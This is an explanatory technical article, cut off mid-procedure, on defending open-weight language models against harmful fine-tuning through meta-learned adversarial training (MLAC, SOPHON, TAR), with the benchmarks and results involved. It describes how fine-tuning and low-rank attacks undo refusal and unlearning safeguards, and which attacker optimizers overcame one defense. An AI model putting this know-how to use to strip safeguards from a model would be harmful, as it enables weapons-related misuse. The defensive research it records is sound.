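# Meta-learned adversarial training against simulated fine-tuning attacks

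## What the training is for and the ideas it rests on

Meta-learned adversarial training against simulated fine-tuning attacks prepares a language model for public release. The developer copies the model, trains the copy on harmful material as an attacker might, measures how harmful the copy has become, and then changes the original so that the next copy will be less harmful after the same training. After many rounds, the developer releases the original. "Adversarial" means that the developer trains against simulated attacks. "Meta-learned" refers to meta-learning, a branch of machine learning that trains a model based on how it will turn out after further training. Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC, 2022) introduced the idea, and tampering attack resistance (TAR, 2024) applied it to modern chat models.

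### Why released weights need protection of their own

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model writes. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send in requests can filter the traffic, cut off abusers and change the model at will. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and from then on anyone can run the model privately and alter it.

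In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reviewed the other protections available to developers and found each of them weak once the weights are released. Licences can be enforced only against people a court can find and reach. Meta required people to apply for access to Llama, but its weights still appeared on BitTorrent. Users can remove a content filter that ships with an open model by deleting a few lines of code. Henderson and colleagues concluded that developers should expect weights to become generally accessible and should build a last layer of defense into them.

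The threat to that layer is fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples. At each step, the computer takes some examples and calculates a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired text a low probability. It then finds the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Companies and hobbyists routinely fine-tune models for their own purposes.

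Fine-tuning can easily reverse refusal training, and the usual explanation is that refusal training leaves the model's underlying ability intact. A chat model gets its knowledge of weapons from pretraining, the long and expensive first phase of training on a vast body of text. It later learns, from far less data, to refuse to discuss them. An attacker therefore only has to train the model to answer, without teaching it any chemistry. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues note in *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, that a few harmful examples can suppress refusals and that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them by accident.

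Unlearning should do better because it tries to delete the knowledge itself. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, trained models so that their internal activations on hazardous text moved toward those of a novice, while their activations on other text stayed about the same. They had in mind a model behind a company's interface, where the company can run unlearning after any fine-tuning by customers. If the weights are open, an attacker can fine-tune the model after unlearning. It is also unclear whether unlearning removes the knowledge at all. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) tests this by fine-tuning mainly on datasets too small or too unrelated to teach anything hazardous, so any hazardous knowledge that returns must have survived in the weights. In examples from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), a briefly retrained model again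 answers about as well as the original did.

Attackers can fine-tune every weight, which is called full-parameter fine-tuning, or train only a small addition to the weights. They usually do the second with low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). This method freezes each original weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and replaces it with W₀ + BA, where B has size d × r and A has size r × k. Only B and A are trained, and the rank r is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the attacker trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank. On the largest GPT-3 model, their method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and memory use by a factor of three.

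Low-rank fine-tuning lets an attacker use cheaper hardware and gives a defender a second kind of attack to worry about. Full-parameter fine-tuning can in principle reach any weights that low-rank fine-tuning can, but the two take different paths to them, so a defense that blocks one does not necessarily block the other.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker can do. Here the defender moves first and only once, by publishing the weights. The attacker then chooses everything else: the harmful data, the loss, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate and the number of steps. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the attacker's advantage in choosing a training budget after receiving the defended weights, when the defender can no longer respond.

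A defender cannot stop an attacker who has enough money to train a new model from scratch. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, therefore assume an attacker who will not spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining. They give 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable budget. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, also exclude attackers with larger budgets and leave them to compute governance. Henderson and colleagues aim to make the harmful use require so much data or compute that the attacker would rather start from scratch.

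The five hundred steps in the example use a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining, so an attacker could train for many times as long and still be within the assumed threat model.

Rosati and colleagues distinguish strong from weak resistance. Under strong resistance, the model's harmfulness score never exceeds an acceptable maximum, however many steps the attacker takes. Under weak resistance, the score may eventually exceed that maximum, but the defender tries to delay this until the attacker's budget runs out. Training against simulated attacks of K steps directly targets weak resistance up to step K. Protection beyond step K depends on generalization, and only testing can establish it.

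This threat model excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals without changing its weights, so a tamper-resistant model may still be easy to jailbreak. Tamirisa and colleagues consider only supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model on written examples of the desired output. Rosati and colleagues also exclude attacks that use reinforcement learning or edit the model directly.

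### Two loops

Ordinary safety training lowers a loss at the weights the developer has. The change here is to lower it at the weights the attacker will have. The defender looks for weights from which a fine-tuning attack still ends in a model that fails at the harmful task, and which, left alone, still do everything else well. Tamirisa and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big]\;+\;\lambda_{\text{retain}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

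Here θ denotes the weights to be released, and attack(θ) denotes the weights after a fine-tuning attack that starts from θ. 𝒜_train is the set of attacks the defender simulates during training, and 𝔼 is the average over attacks drawn from it. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low when the attack has failed, and the retain loss L_retain is low when ordinary abilities are intact. Each loss has its own data, 𝒟_TR or 𝒟_retain, and the two λs set the trade-off between resistance and ordinary abilities.

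With a single simulated attack of K steps of plain gradient descent, one round of training looks like this:

```
copy:        θ′₀ = θ
inner loop:  θ′ₖ = θ′ₖ₋₁ − α ∇L_harm(θ′ₖ₋₁)      for k = 1, …, K
outer loop:  θ  ←  θ − η ∇_θ [ λ_TR · L_TR(θ′_K) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ) ]
```

In the inner loop, the defender simulates the attack by lowering the harmful loss L_harm on a copy of the model with learning rate α. In the outer loop, the defender takes one step of defensive training with learning rate η, then discards the attacked copy and starts again from the new θ. This step changes θ, but L_TR depends on the attacked weights θ′_K, so the defender needs to know how a small change in θ would alter θ′_K. The derivative that accounts for this is called the meta-gradient. MAML, a meta-learning method from 2017, uses the same two loops for the opposite purpose, to find weights from which a model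 learns new tasks quickly.

The retain loss is computed at θ, not at attack(θ), so the objective does not keep the attacked copy useful. Tamirisa and colleagues regard any resulting loss of usefulness as the attacker's problem. Some related methods are designed to cause that loss. Zloczower and colleagues give a general form, L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), in which L_align keeps the released model safe and useful and R penalizes the attacked copy θ′. A defender can make R large when the copy is harmful or when it is still competent at harmless work.

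The average over 𝒜_train is a more serious problem. The defender trains against attacks drawn from a list, but a real attacker needs only one attack that works and can use one that isn't on the list. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) sorts the possible mismatches between simulated and real attacks into differences in the harmful data, the adaptation strategy and the model's initialization.

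The forget set is data that represents the ability training should block, and the retain set represents the abilities it should keep. Li and colleagues built their forget set for biology from research papers. They settled on general Wikipedia text for the retain set because text close to the forbidden subject tended to reteach that subject. Tamirisa and colleagues also apply the terms to test questions, using "forget" accuracy for scores on benchmark questions about the hazardous subject and "retain" accuracy for scores on questions about other subjects.

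### What a defense has to show

A defended model should do badly at the harmful task both on release and after an attack, and do about as well as the original at everything else. Without the requirement to preserve other abilities, resistance would be trivially easy to get. Tamirisa and colleagues give the example of a safeguard that overwrites the weights with noise. The resulting model writes harmless gibberish, and after 500 steps of fine-tuning it would still be far from working, since turning random numbers into a language model takes pretraining, which the attacker is assumed to be unable to afford. This safeguard is perfectly resistant, but it leaves the model useless. Real defenses can do less damage than this and still get part of their resistance from it. A figure for resistance therefore means little without a measure of how much ability the model lost.

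Rosati and colleagues add two conditions, generalization and trainability. Because the defender will not have the attacker's data, generalization should be tested on examples not used to build the defense. Trainability means that honest users can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks at about the usual speed. The researchers treat trainability as optional, but they expect that without it, people with no bad intentions would come under pressure to remove the defense.

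An attack can also fail by damaging the model so much that it complies with every harmful request but is too incoherent to be of much use to the attacker. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if general capability largely survives, and in their main experiments they allow a relative drop of at most 10% on a knowledge test. It also helps to run the same attack on an undefended model. If that model stays harmless too, the attack was too weak for the test to provide evidence that the defense works.

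### Two kinds of safeguard and four measures

TAR's developers applied it to two kinds of safeguard. Knowledge restriction aims to make a model unable to give hazardous answers, while refusal aims to make it decline to give answers it could supply. An attacker has to change the model's behavior to defeat refusal, but has to restore or add the hazardous knowledge to defeat knowledge restriction. Researchers score each safeguard on both harm and ordinary ability, because a model that outputs only noise would be harmless but useless.

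| Measure | What it records | Expected score with random weights | What the defender wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Accuracy on questions close to hazardous knowledge | 25% | Near 25% before and after the attack |
| MMLU | Accuracy on general academic questions | 25% | Close to the original model at release |
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful test requests answered harmfully | Near 0% | Low before and after the attack |
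| MT-Bench | Graded quality of conversation | Near the bottom of the scale | Close to the original model at release |

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of Li and colleagues, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. An early version had 4,157 questions; Tamirisa and colleagues use 3,668. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions are proxies for dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote them about its precursors, its components and closely related topics, and left out the most sensitive material. According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but a high score does not prove the model dangerous, because it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. How far a score can fall before it reaches chance also varies by subject. Zephyr-7B, an open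 chat model, scores 65.5% on the biology questions but 42.9% on the cybersecurity ones, which is only 18 points above guessing.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has the same four-choice format and covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out the subjects related to the blocked field, where a good defense might well lower accuracy somewhat. Pairing WMDP with MMLU is still standard, as in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026).

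For refusal, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where f_T(x_i) is the model's reply, T tokens (word fragments) long, to the i-th of N test prompts, and y is the harmful behavior in question. The classifier c returns 1 if the reply exhibits that behavior and 0 if it does not. Tamirisa and colleagues put a fixed set of HarmBench prompts to the model after each fine-tuning attack.

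A great deal depends on c. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 1,040 replies from two models to eight automatic evaluators and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Their human annotator put the two models at 4.2% and 5.0%. The crudest evaluator only searches for refusal phrases and counts every other reply as a success. It would therefore count gibberish as a success, which matters here because fine-tuning can break the model. Large differences hold across evaluators, since all eight ranked a much stronger attack far above a weaker one. But a gap of a few points between two studies that used different evaluators may come from the evaluators alone.

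Conversation needs its own test because, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) argues, MMLU cannot effectively distinguish a chat model that people like from the base model it was built on. The paper's MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, reasoning and coding, and a strong language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 as the judge agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another, though such judges tend to favor long answers.

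## Origins: from fast adaptation to blocked adaptation

The two-loop procedure comes from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced MAML in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) so that a model could learn a new task from a few examples. During training, MAML measures how well the model adapts to new tasks and changes the weights to improve that adaptation. Ordinary pretraining often produces features that help with later tasks, but it doesn't include this measurement.

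### MAML

MAML needs a collection of related tasks. In image recognition, each task might be to tell five kinds of object apart, with a different five each time. In every round, the algorithm draws several tasks. For each task i, it copies the current weights θ and takes one or a few gradient steps on a small set of examples. With a single step of size α, the adapted copy is

$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

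The algorithm then measures the copy's loss on fresh examples from the same task and updates the original weights with step size β:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta'_i)$$

Researchers usually check the error on unseen examples only at the end of training. MAML makes that error the quantity to lower.

Finn and colleagues illustrated the idea by training a small network on sine waves of different heights and shifts, so that it could fit each wave well after one gradient step on ten points. They pretrained a second network on all the waves at once. It could not adapt to a new wave from five points, because the different waves had given it contradictory targets for the same input. The MAML network adapted successfully, and when all the points lay in one half of the range, it still inferred the shape of the other half. On MiniImagenet, a standard set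 of photographs, MAML reached 48.7% accuracy on five new classes after seeing one example of each, compared with 28.9% for a fine-tuning baseline and 20% for guessing. A first-order approximation, which ignores how the adapted weights depend on the starting weights, did nearly as well.

The sine-wave network also kept improving over further gradient steps, although it was trained only to do well after the first. Similarly, a defender who simulates short attacks needs the defense to hold against longer ones. This is harder because extra attack steps work against the defense, whereas extra steps from a MAML initialization keep lowering the loss that MAML was meant to lower.

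### Blocking a task

Henderson and colleagues, including Finn, pursued the opposite aim. They defined task blocking as training a model so that it stays useful for desired tasks but is harder to adapt to a harmful one. They called the result a self-destructing model, although its weights are only a bad starting point for the harmful task and nothing is triggered or erased.

To measure how bad, they compared the released model with one whose weights are random. An attacker can always throw the pretrained weights away and start from random ones, so a defense can't be expected to make things worse than that. For an attacker with n examples, they defined the advantage of starting from the released weights as

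$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\big)$$

Here D_n is the attacker's dataset, θʳ is a random initialization and 𝓜 is a score such as accuracy on the harmful task. 𝓕 is the set of fine-tuning procedures the attacker can try, and each maximum is the score of the best one. If the best attack reaches 80% accuracy from the released weights and 65% from random weights, pretraining still gives the attacker a 15-point advantage. For an ideal self-destructing model, this difference should average zero or less across dataset sizes.

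This measure fits the case where an attacker has little data. With plenty of data, even a randomly initialized model may eventually learn the harmful task, and pretraining mainly saves time. Henderson and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, which is how much compute an attacker saves by starting from the released weights instead of random ones to reach a fixed level of performance. They left experiments on it to later work.

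Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, studied mathematically how to slow an attacker down in linear models. They used the condition number of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. Gradient descent generally converges slowly when this number is large. Their training method adds terms to the loss that control the condition number, and they reported that it also worked on deep networks.

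Both of Henderson and colleagues' measures assume that the developer has identified which harmful task to block and has data for it. That data may be dangerous to collect.

### MLAC line by line

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) was their algorithm for task blocking. They applied it to a classifier built from two parts: an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers called features, and a small final layer, called a head, which turns the features into a label. The encoder is the part to protect. In slightly simplified form, the algorithm is:

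```
 1  start with  θ = pretrained encoder,   w_d = head for the desired task
 2              w_h = adversary's head,   α_h = adversary's learning rate
 3  repeat:
 4      draw an adaptation method f, a desired-task batch b_d,
        K harmful batches to train on, and a fresh harmful batch b_h
 5      inner loop:  (θ′₁, w′₁), …, (θ′_K, w′_K)  ←  f(θ, w_h, α_h)
 6      ℓ_h  =  (1/K) Σₖ L_harm(θ′ₖ, w′ₖ ; b_h)
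 7      ℓ_d  =  L_desired(θ, w_d ; b_d)
 8      θ         ←  θ − η ∇(ℓ_d − ℓ_h)
 9      w_h, α_h  ←  (w_h, α_h) − η_h ∇ℓ_h
10      w_d       ←  w_d − η_d ∇ℓ_d
```

Line 5 simulates the attack by fine-tuning a copy of the encoder, together with the adversary's head, for K steps on the harmful task and keeping the weights from every step. Line 6 tests all K versions on harmful examples that the attack did not train on and averages their losses. Because every step counts equally, the average also covers an attacker who stops early.

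MAML subtracts the gradient of the loss after adaptation, which lowers that loss. MLAC reverses this aim in line 8 by putting a minus sign in front of the harmful-task loss ℓ_h, so the same kind of update makes the adapted copies worse at the harmful task. The update also lowers the desired-task loss ℓ_d, which keeps the encoder useful.

Line 9 trains the adversary by updating the head w_h and the learning rate α_h to lower ℓ_h, which the encoder is trained to raise. This keeps the simulated attack strong. If the attack always started from an untrained head or used a badly chosen learning rate, the encoder might defeat that attack but remain vulnerable to a better one. Line 10 updates the desired-task head to keep up with the changing encoder.

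On a binary task, the encoder can drive the harmful loss very high by making the classifier confidently wrong on every example. An attacker who noticed this could swap the two labels and have a nearly perfect classifier. Henderson and colleagues guarded against this with a calibration step before line 6. At each inner step, they found the matrix W, with entries between −1 and 1, that turned the classifier's two raw outputs into the best possible predictions on the harmful batch. They measured the loss only after applying W. Making the classifier always wrong therefore no longer produces a high loss, since W can swap its outputs back.

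Calibration also limits how high the loss can go. Setting W to all zeros makes both labels equally likely and gives a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, so the best W can do no worse. The encoder can therefore raise the calibrated loss only to ln 2, which it reaches when the outputs contain nothing that W can use. An ordinary cross-entropy loss has no such limit, and this caused trouble when other researchers applied MLAC to larger models.

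### The gender and profession experiment

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession. The defense was meant to block a model from learning to identify gender while preserving its ability to learn to identify profession. On the original texts, a randomly initialized model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from only ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for a defense to remove. The researchers therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", which made identifying gender hard enough for pretraining to matter.

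The model was BERT-tiny, a language encoder with about four million parameters, and MLAC ran on it for 50,000 meta-training steps. Each simulated attacker then received a small sample of labeled biographies and had 50 trials to find the best learning rate, batch size, maximum number of steps and choice of layers to freeze. Attackers could tune these settings on the full evaluation set, which real attackers with little data would not have, so the comparison favored the attack. The researchers repeated the search six times with different random seeds and data samples.

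At every dataset size, the MLAC model was about as hard to adapt to gender identification as a model with random weights. Fine-tuning worked about as well on a model trained with an older method, adversarial censoring, as on a model with no defense.

Edwards and Storkey (2015) introduced adversarial censoring in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* as a way to hide sensitive information contained in data. In one experiment, an encoder processed census records so that a classifier could predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, while another network, the adversary, was trained to predict the person's gender from the encoder's output. Training alternated between the adversary, which learned to detect gender, and the encoder, which learned to hide it. A further loss kept the encoder's output useful for predicting income.

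MLAC with K = 0 and no calibration is the same as Edwards and Storkey's method. The adversary reads the features but never changes the encoder that produces them. This is enough to hide the information if the other party receives only the features, as Edwards and Storkey assumed. But an attacker who has the weights can retrain the encoder until its features contain the hidden information again.

Henderson and colleagues varied the number of inner steps to check that the simulated attack was responsible for the difference. Sixteen steps were enough to bring performance on the harmful task close to that of a randomly initialized model, although the attackers could fine-tune for up to 1,000 steps. Calibration had a smaller effect, modestly improving blocking on average across inner loops of 0, 4 and 16 steps.

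The attackers in this experiment had little data, so the gap between 16 and 1,000 steps is weaker evidence than it seems that protection can outlast the simulated attack. Further passes over the same few biographies may have taught the model little new. An attacker with a large dataset could make much better use of 1,000 steps, but the experiment did not include one.

On the retained task, identifying professions, the blocked model did better than ordinary BERT-tiny after fine-tuning on a few examples. The researchers pointed out that this comparison was unequal, because the blocked model's defensive training had included the profession task. They did not test whether the model could still learn other harmless tasks. They also left low-rank and similar fine-tuning methods, related harmful datasets and larger models to future work.

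A binary label is also much easier to block than an ability to write. The harmful task here had only two possible answers, and its output could be made random without affecting the profession prediction. A language model uses the same output layer for hazardous and harmless text, which share much of their vocabulary and grammar. The random baseline also means something different for a language model. A small classifier with random weights can learn to sort biographies, but a randomly initialized language model needs full pretraining, so matching that baseline would remove almost all of the attacker's advantage.

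### SOPHON and image models

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, applied the approach to image classifiers and to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their goal, which they called non-fine-tunable learning, extends non-transferable learning, which trains a model to do badly in a chosen domain but mostly does not account for an attacker who fine-tunes the model there. Like Henderson and colleagues, they compared their attacks with training from scratch.

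Each round of SOPHON simulates three attacks of 50 steps. An attack either starts from the whole model or replaces the final layer with a random one. All attacks use the Adam optimizer, and each draws its learning rate from five values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² and its batch size from five values between 50 and 250. MLAC instead trains its adversary's learning rate. As in MLAC, the losses from all the steps count toward the update. SOPHON uses a first-order approximation of the gradient to save computation.

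MLAC combines the harmful and desired losses in one update to the encoder, while SOPHON alternates between them. A suppression step changes the weights so that the attacks do worse in the restricted domain, and a reinforcement step then trains the model normally on its original task. The main experiments repeated these two steps 800 times.

Deng and colleagues spent much of their effort on the suppression loss. Cross-entropy penalizes a classifier according to the probability p it gives the correct class, with a loss of −log p. Reversing the sign makes the classifier worse, but the size of the gradient on the correct class's raw output is 1 − p. At p = 0.9 this is 0.1, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.99. The worse the classifier gets, the harder the training pushes, and in their tests the loss jumped abruptly or stopped being a valid number. They designed replacements whose gradients shrink as suppression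 succeeds:

- **Inverse cross-entropy** lowers −log(1 − p). The gradient on the correct class's output now has size p, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.01 in the same example.
- **Divergence from the uniform distribution** pushes the classifier toward giving all C classes the same probability, 1/C. The gradient vanishes when it gets there.
- **Denial of service**, for diffusion models, trains the model to predict zero where it should predict the noise in an image.

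Of the two classifier losses, inverse cross-entropy needs the correct labels and blocks only the task those labels define. A developer could use it to suppress the classification of faces by race while leaving other classifications of the same faces possible. The uniform loss needs only the images and suppresses every classification of them.

Inverse cross-entropy also brings back the problem that MLAC's calibration was meant to solve, because it rewards a classifier for avoiding the right answer. In some of Deng and colleagues' runs with low learning rates, the protected model scored about 1% on ten equally common classes after fine-tuning, when guessing would score 10%. Scores below chance suggest that the model still recognized the correct class and avoided it. Deng and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit this.

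### How well SOPHON held

SOPHON's main classification test used CAFormer, a network trained on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The defense blocked it from learning CIFAR-10, another ten-class set. The test split the CIFAR-10 training images between defender and attacker, so the attacker fine-tuned on images the defense had not used. After 20 epochs (passes through the data), the unprotected model reached 84.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the SOPHON model reached 15.2%. An earlier non-transferable learning method gave almost no protection, since its model still reached 84.4%. SOPHON lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%.

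Results were similar for four other restricted image sets and four other network designs. A diffusion model protected against learning to generate faces had a denoising error of 0.705 after 20 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 0.479 for a model trained on faces from scratch.

These attacks used the Momentum optimizer, which applies the same learning rate to every weight. Optimizers that adapt the learning rate to each weight did much better. Deng and colleagues extended the adaptive-optimizer attacks to 50 epochs because accuracy was still rising at 20. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

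| Attacker's optimizer | From scratch, 20 epochs | Undefended model, 20 epochs | SOPHON model, 20 epochs | SOPHON model, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 85.0 | 10.6 | not run |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 84.6 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 87.3 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 89.9 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

Attackers who kept training with Adam or Adadelta ended up 12 to 14 points above training from scratch, a partial success by the paper's own definition. This took them 40 to 50 epochs, which Deng and colleagues estimated as ten times the effort of training from scratch, so the defense did slow them down. But SOPHON had been trained against simulated Adam attacks throughout, and Adam still overcame the defense when the attack ran for thousands of steps instead of 50. Adagrad's average is misleading because its results were split between runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points.

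The same kind of erosion appears in later defenses for language models, as Zloczower and colleagues found when they let attacks continue.

*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) ran a broader test of SOPHON and four related methods against 15 attacks, and also found their robustness unsatisfactory. Some of the attacks fine-tuned a model only on data from its original, permitted domain. Deng and colleagues had not evaluated that kind of attack, although earlier work had used it to undo other non-transferable models with less than a tenth of the original data.

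### The first attempts on a large language model

No one had tried either method on a model that generates text. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted both to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has roughly two thousand times as many parameters as BERT-tiny, and compared them with TAR. They called the adapted versions MLAC-AR and SOPHON-AR. AR stands for autoregressive, meaning the model generates one token at a time.

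MLAC-AR negated the simulated attacker's cross-entropy loss. Training diverged across a range of settings, so the loss was capped at the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For Llama-3's 128,256 tokens, this is about 11.8, the loss of a model that assigns every token the same probability. The cap partly reproduces the effect of MLAC's calibration, which held the binary loss at chance level, but it does not check whether a wrong output still reveals the right one. SOPHON-AR kept SOPHON's alternating updates and inverse cross-entropy loss.

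The table shows MMLU accuracy at release and average WMDP accuracy after the fine-tuning attacks, both in percent, with chance at 25%.

| Model | Biosecurity: MMLU | Biosecurity: WMDP | Chemical: MMLU | Chemical: WMDP | Cybersecurity: MMLU | Cybersecurity: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 68.2 | 46.4 |
| MLAC-AR | 49.1 | 50.6 | 47.8 | 33.6 | 36.0 | 35.1 |
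| SOPHON-AR | 27.2 | 28.3 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 24.4 | 30.4 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 35.2 | 56.5 | 27.1 | 60.7 | 28.6 |

SOPHON-AR's MMLU scores are at or near chance, so it had lost almost all its general knowledge before any attack began. Its WMDP scores are therefore misleading on their own, because they make it look highly resistant. Tamirisa and colleagues tuned it heavily but never got a usable model.

MLAC-AR kept more ability, but its protection was uneven. In biosecurity, it lowered WMDP accuracy to 31.2% at release, but the attacks raised it to 50.6%, about halfway back to the undefended model's score. It did better in cybersecurity but lost 32 points on MMLU, so general damage to the model probably explains some of the resistance. In all three subjects, TAR had higher MMLU scores than MLAC-AR and lower WMDP scores after attack.

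This comparison is limited evidence about the original methods, because the developers of a competing method built and tuned both adaptations, and they mention neither a learned learning rate for the adversary nor calibration when describing MLAC-AR. It does show that the reversed loss could not be carried over unchanged from a small classifier to a chat model. Tamirisa and colleagues found that negated cross-entropy made the attacker's loss explode in the first few inner steps but left it low in the later ones, and they gave TAR a different loss for the attacked copy.

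## The TAR training procedure step by step

TAR training has two phases. First the developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not withstand fine-tuning. Then the developer trains the model against simulated attacks to make the safeguard harder to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues ran this procedure on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model with eight billion parameters, and produced four defended models, one each for biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and refusal. The figures below come from the corrected version of their paper, for which they removed hazardous text from the retain data and trained new models.

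### Random Mapping, the initial safeguard

For the three kinds of hazardous knowledge, the first phase uses a method called Random Mapping, which disrupts how the model internally processes text from the forget set. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state, which every layer reads and adds to. In Llama-3-8B, this list has 4,096 numbers. By the last layer, it holds what the model needs to predict the next token, including information gathered from earlier in the text.

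Random Mapping assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model so that hidden states on the forget set line up with these vectors. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}}\left[1-\left|\frac{h_\theta(x)\cdot r(x)}{\lVert h_\theta(x)\rVert\,\lVert r(x)\rVert}\right|\right]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

h_θ(x) stands for the hidden states on a text x, and r(x) for the random vectors assigned to its tokens. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the first term starts near 1. It falls to 0 as the hidden states line up with their vectors. Tamirisa and colleagues apply this term at every layer. The second term, L_LM,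 is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on the retain set, which keeps the model working on other text.

Because a hash of the token determines the vector, the word "cell" gets the same vector in every sentence. If the mapping were perfect, the direction of a hidden state would depend almost entirely on the current token. The model would have lost nearly everything it had gathered from the surrounding text, leaving it little information for answering a question about that text. The second phase is meant to make this change hard to reverse, because nothing in this loss does so.

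### One outer step

The second phase repeats the same outer step 750 times. In slightly simplified form, for biosecurity:

```
θ₀ ← original weights after Random Mapping
for i = 1, …, 750:
    draw x_TR, a batch of held-out forget-set text
    draw a simulated attack (its data and its learning rate)
    θ′ ← copy of θᵢ₋₁ ;   g_TR ← 0
    for k = 1, …, 64:
        θ′ ← θ′ after one more step of the attack
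        if k is a multiple of 4:
            g_TR ← g_TR + (1/16) · ∇L_TR(θ′ ; x_TR)
    draw x_r, a batch of retain-set text
    g_retain ← ∇[ L_LM(θᵢ₋₁ ; x_r) + ‖h(x_r) − h_ref(x_r)‖² ]
    θᵢ ← θᵢ₋₁ − η (λ_TR · g_TR + λ_retain · g_retain)
release θ₇₅₀
```

**Drawing the attack.** For each kind of knowledge, the defender has a list of six simulated attacks, which vary in their training data and use one of two learning rates. Suppose the defender draws an attack that trains on cell biology text at the higher rate, 4 × 10⁻⁵. The text consists of 7,558 passages that another language model selected from the Pile, a large public text collection. The defender sets aside a fifth of them and leaves about 6,050 for the attack.

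**Running the attack.** The defender copies the current weights, starts a fresh AdamW optimizer and fine-tunes every weight of the copy for 64 steps. With 64 passages in each batch, the attack uses 4,096 passages, about two thirds of those available to it.

About every fourth step, the defender computes the tamper-resistance loss on the copy. For hazardous knowledge, this loss is lowest when the copy is as uncertain as possible about the next token. The defender measures it on text from the fifth of the data that the attack never trains on, because earlier first-order meta-learning had worked less well without such a split. All the measurements within an outer step use the same batch, so differences between them come from the changing weights and not from some passages being harder to predict. This makes the combined gradient less noisy.

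At each measurement, the defender also computes the gradient of the loss and adds it to a running average, g_TR. TAR uses a first-order approximation, so it computes this gradient at the attacked weights and later applies it unchanged to the original weights.

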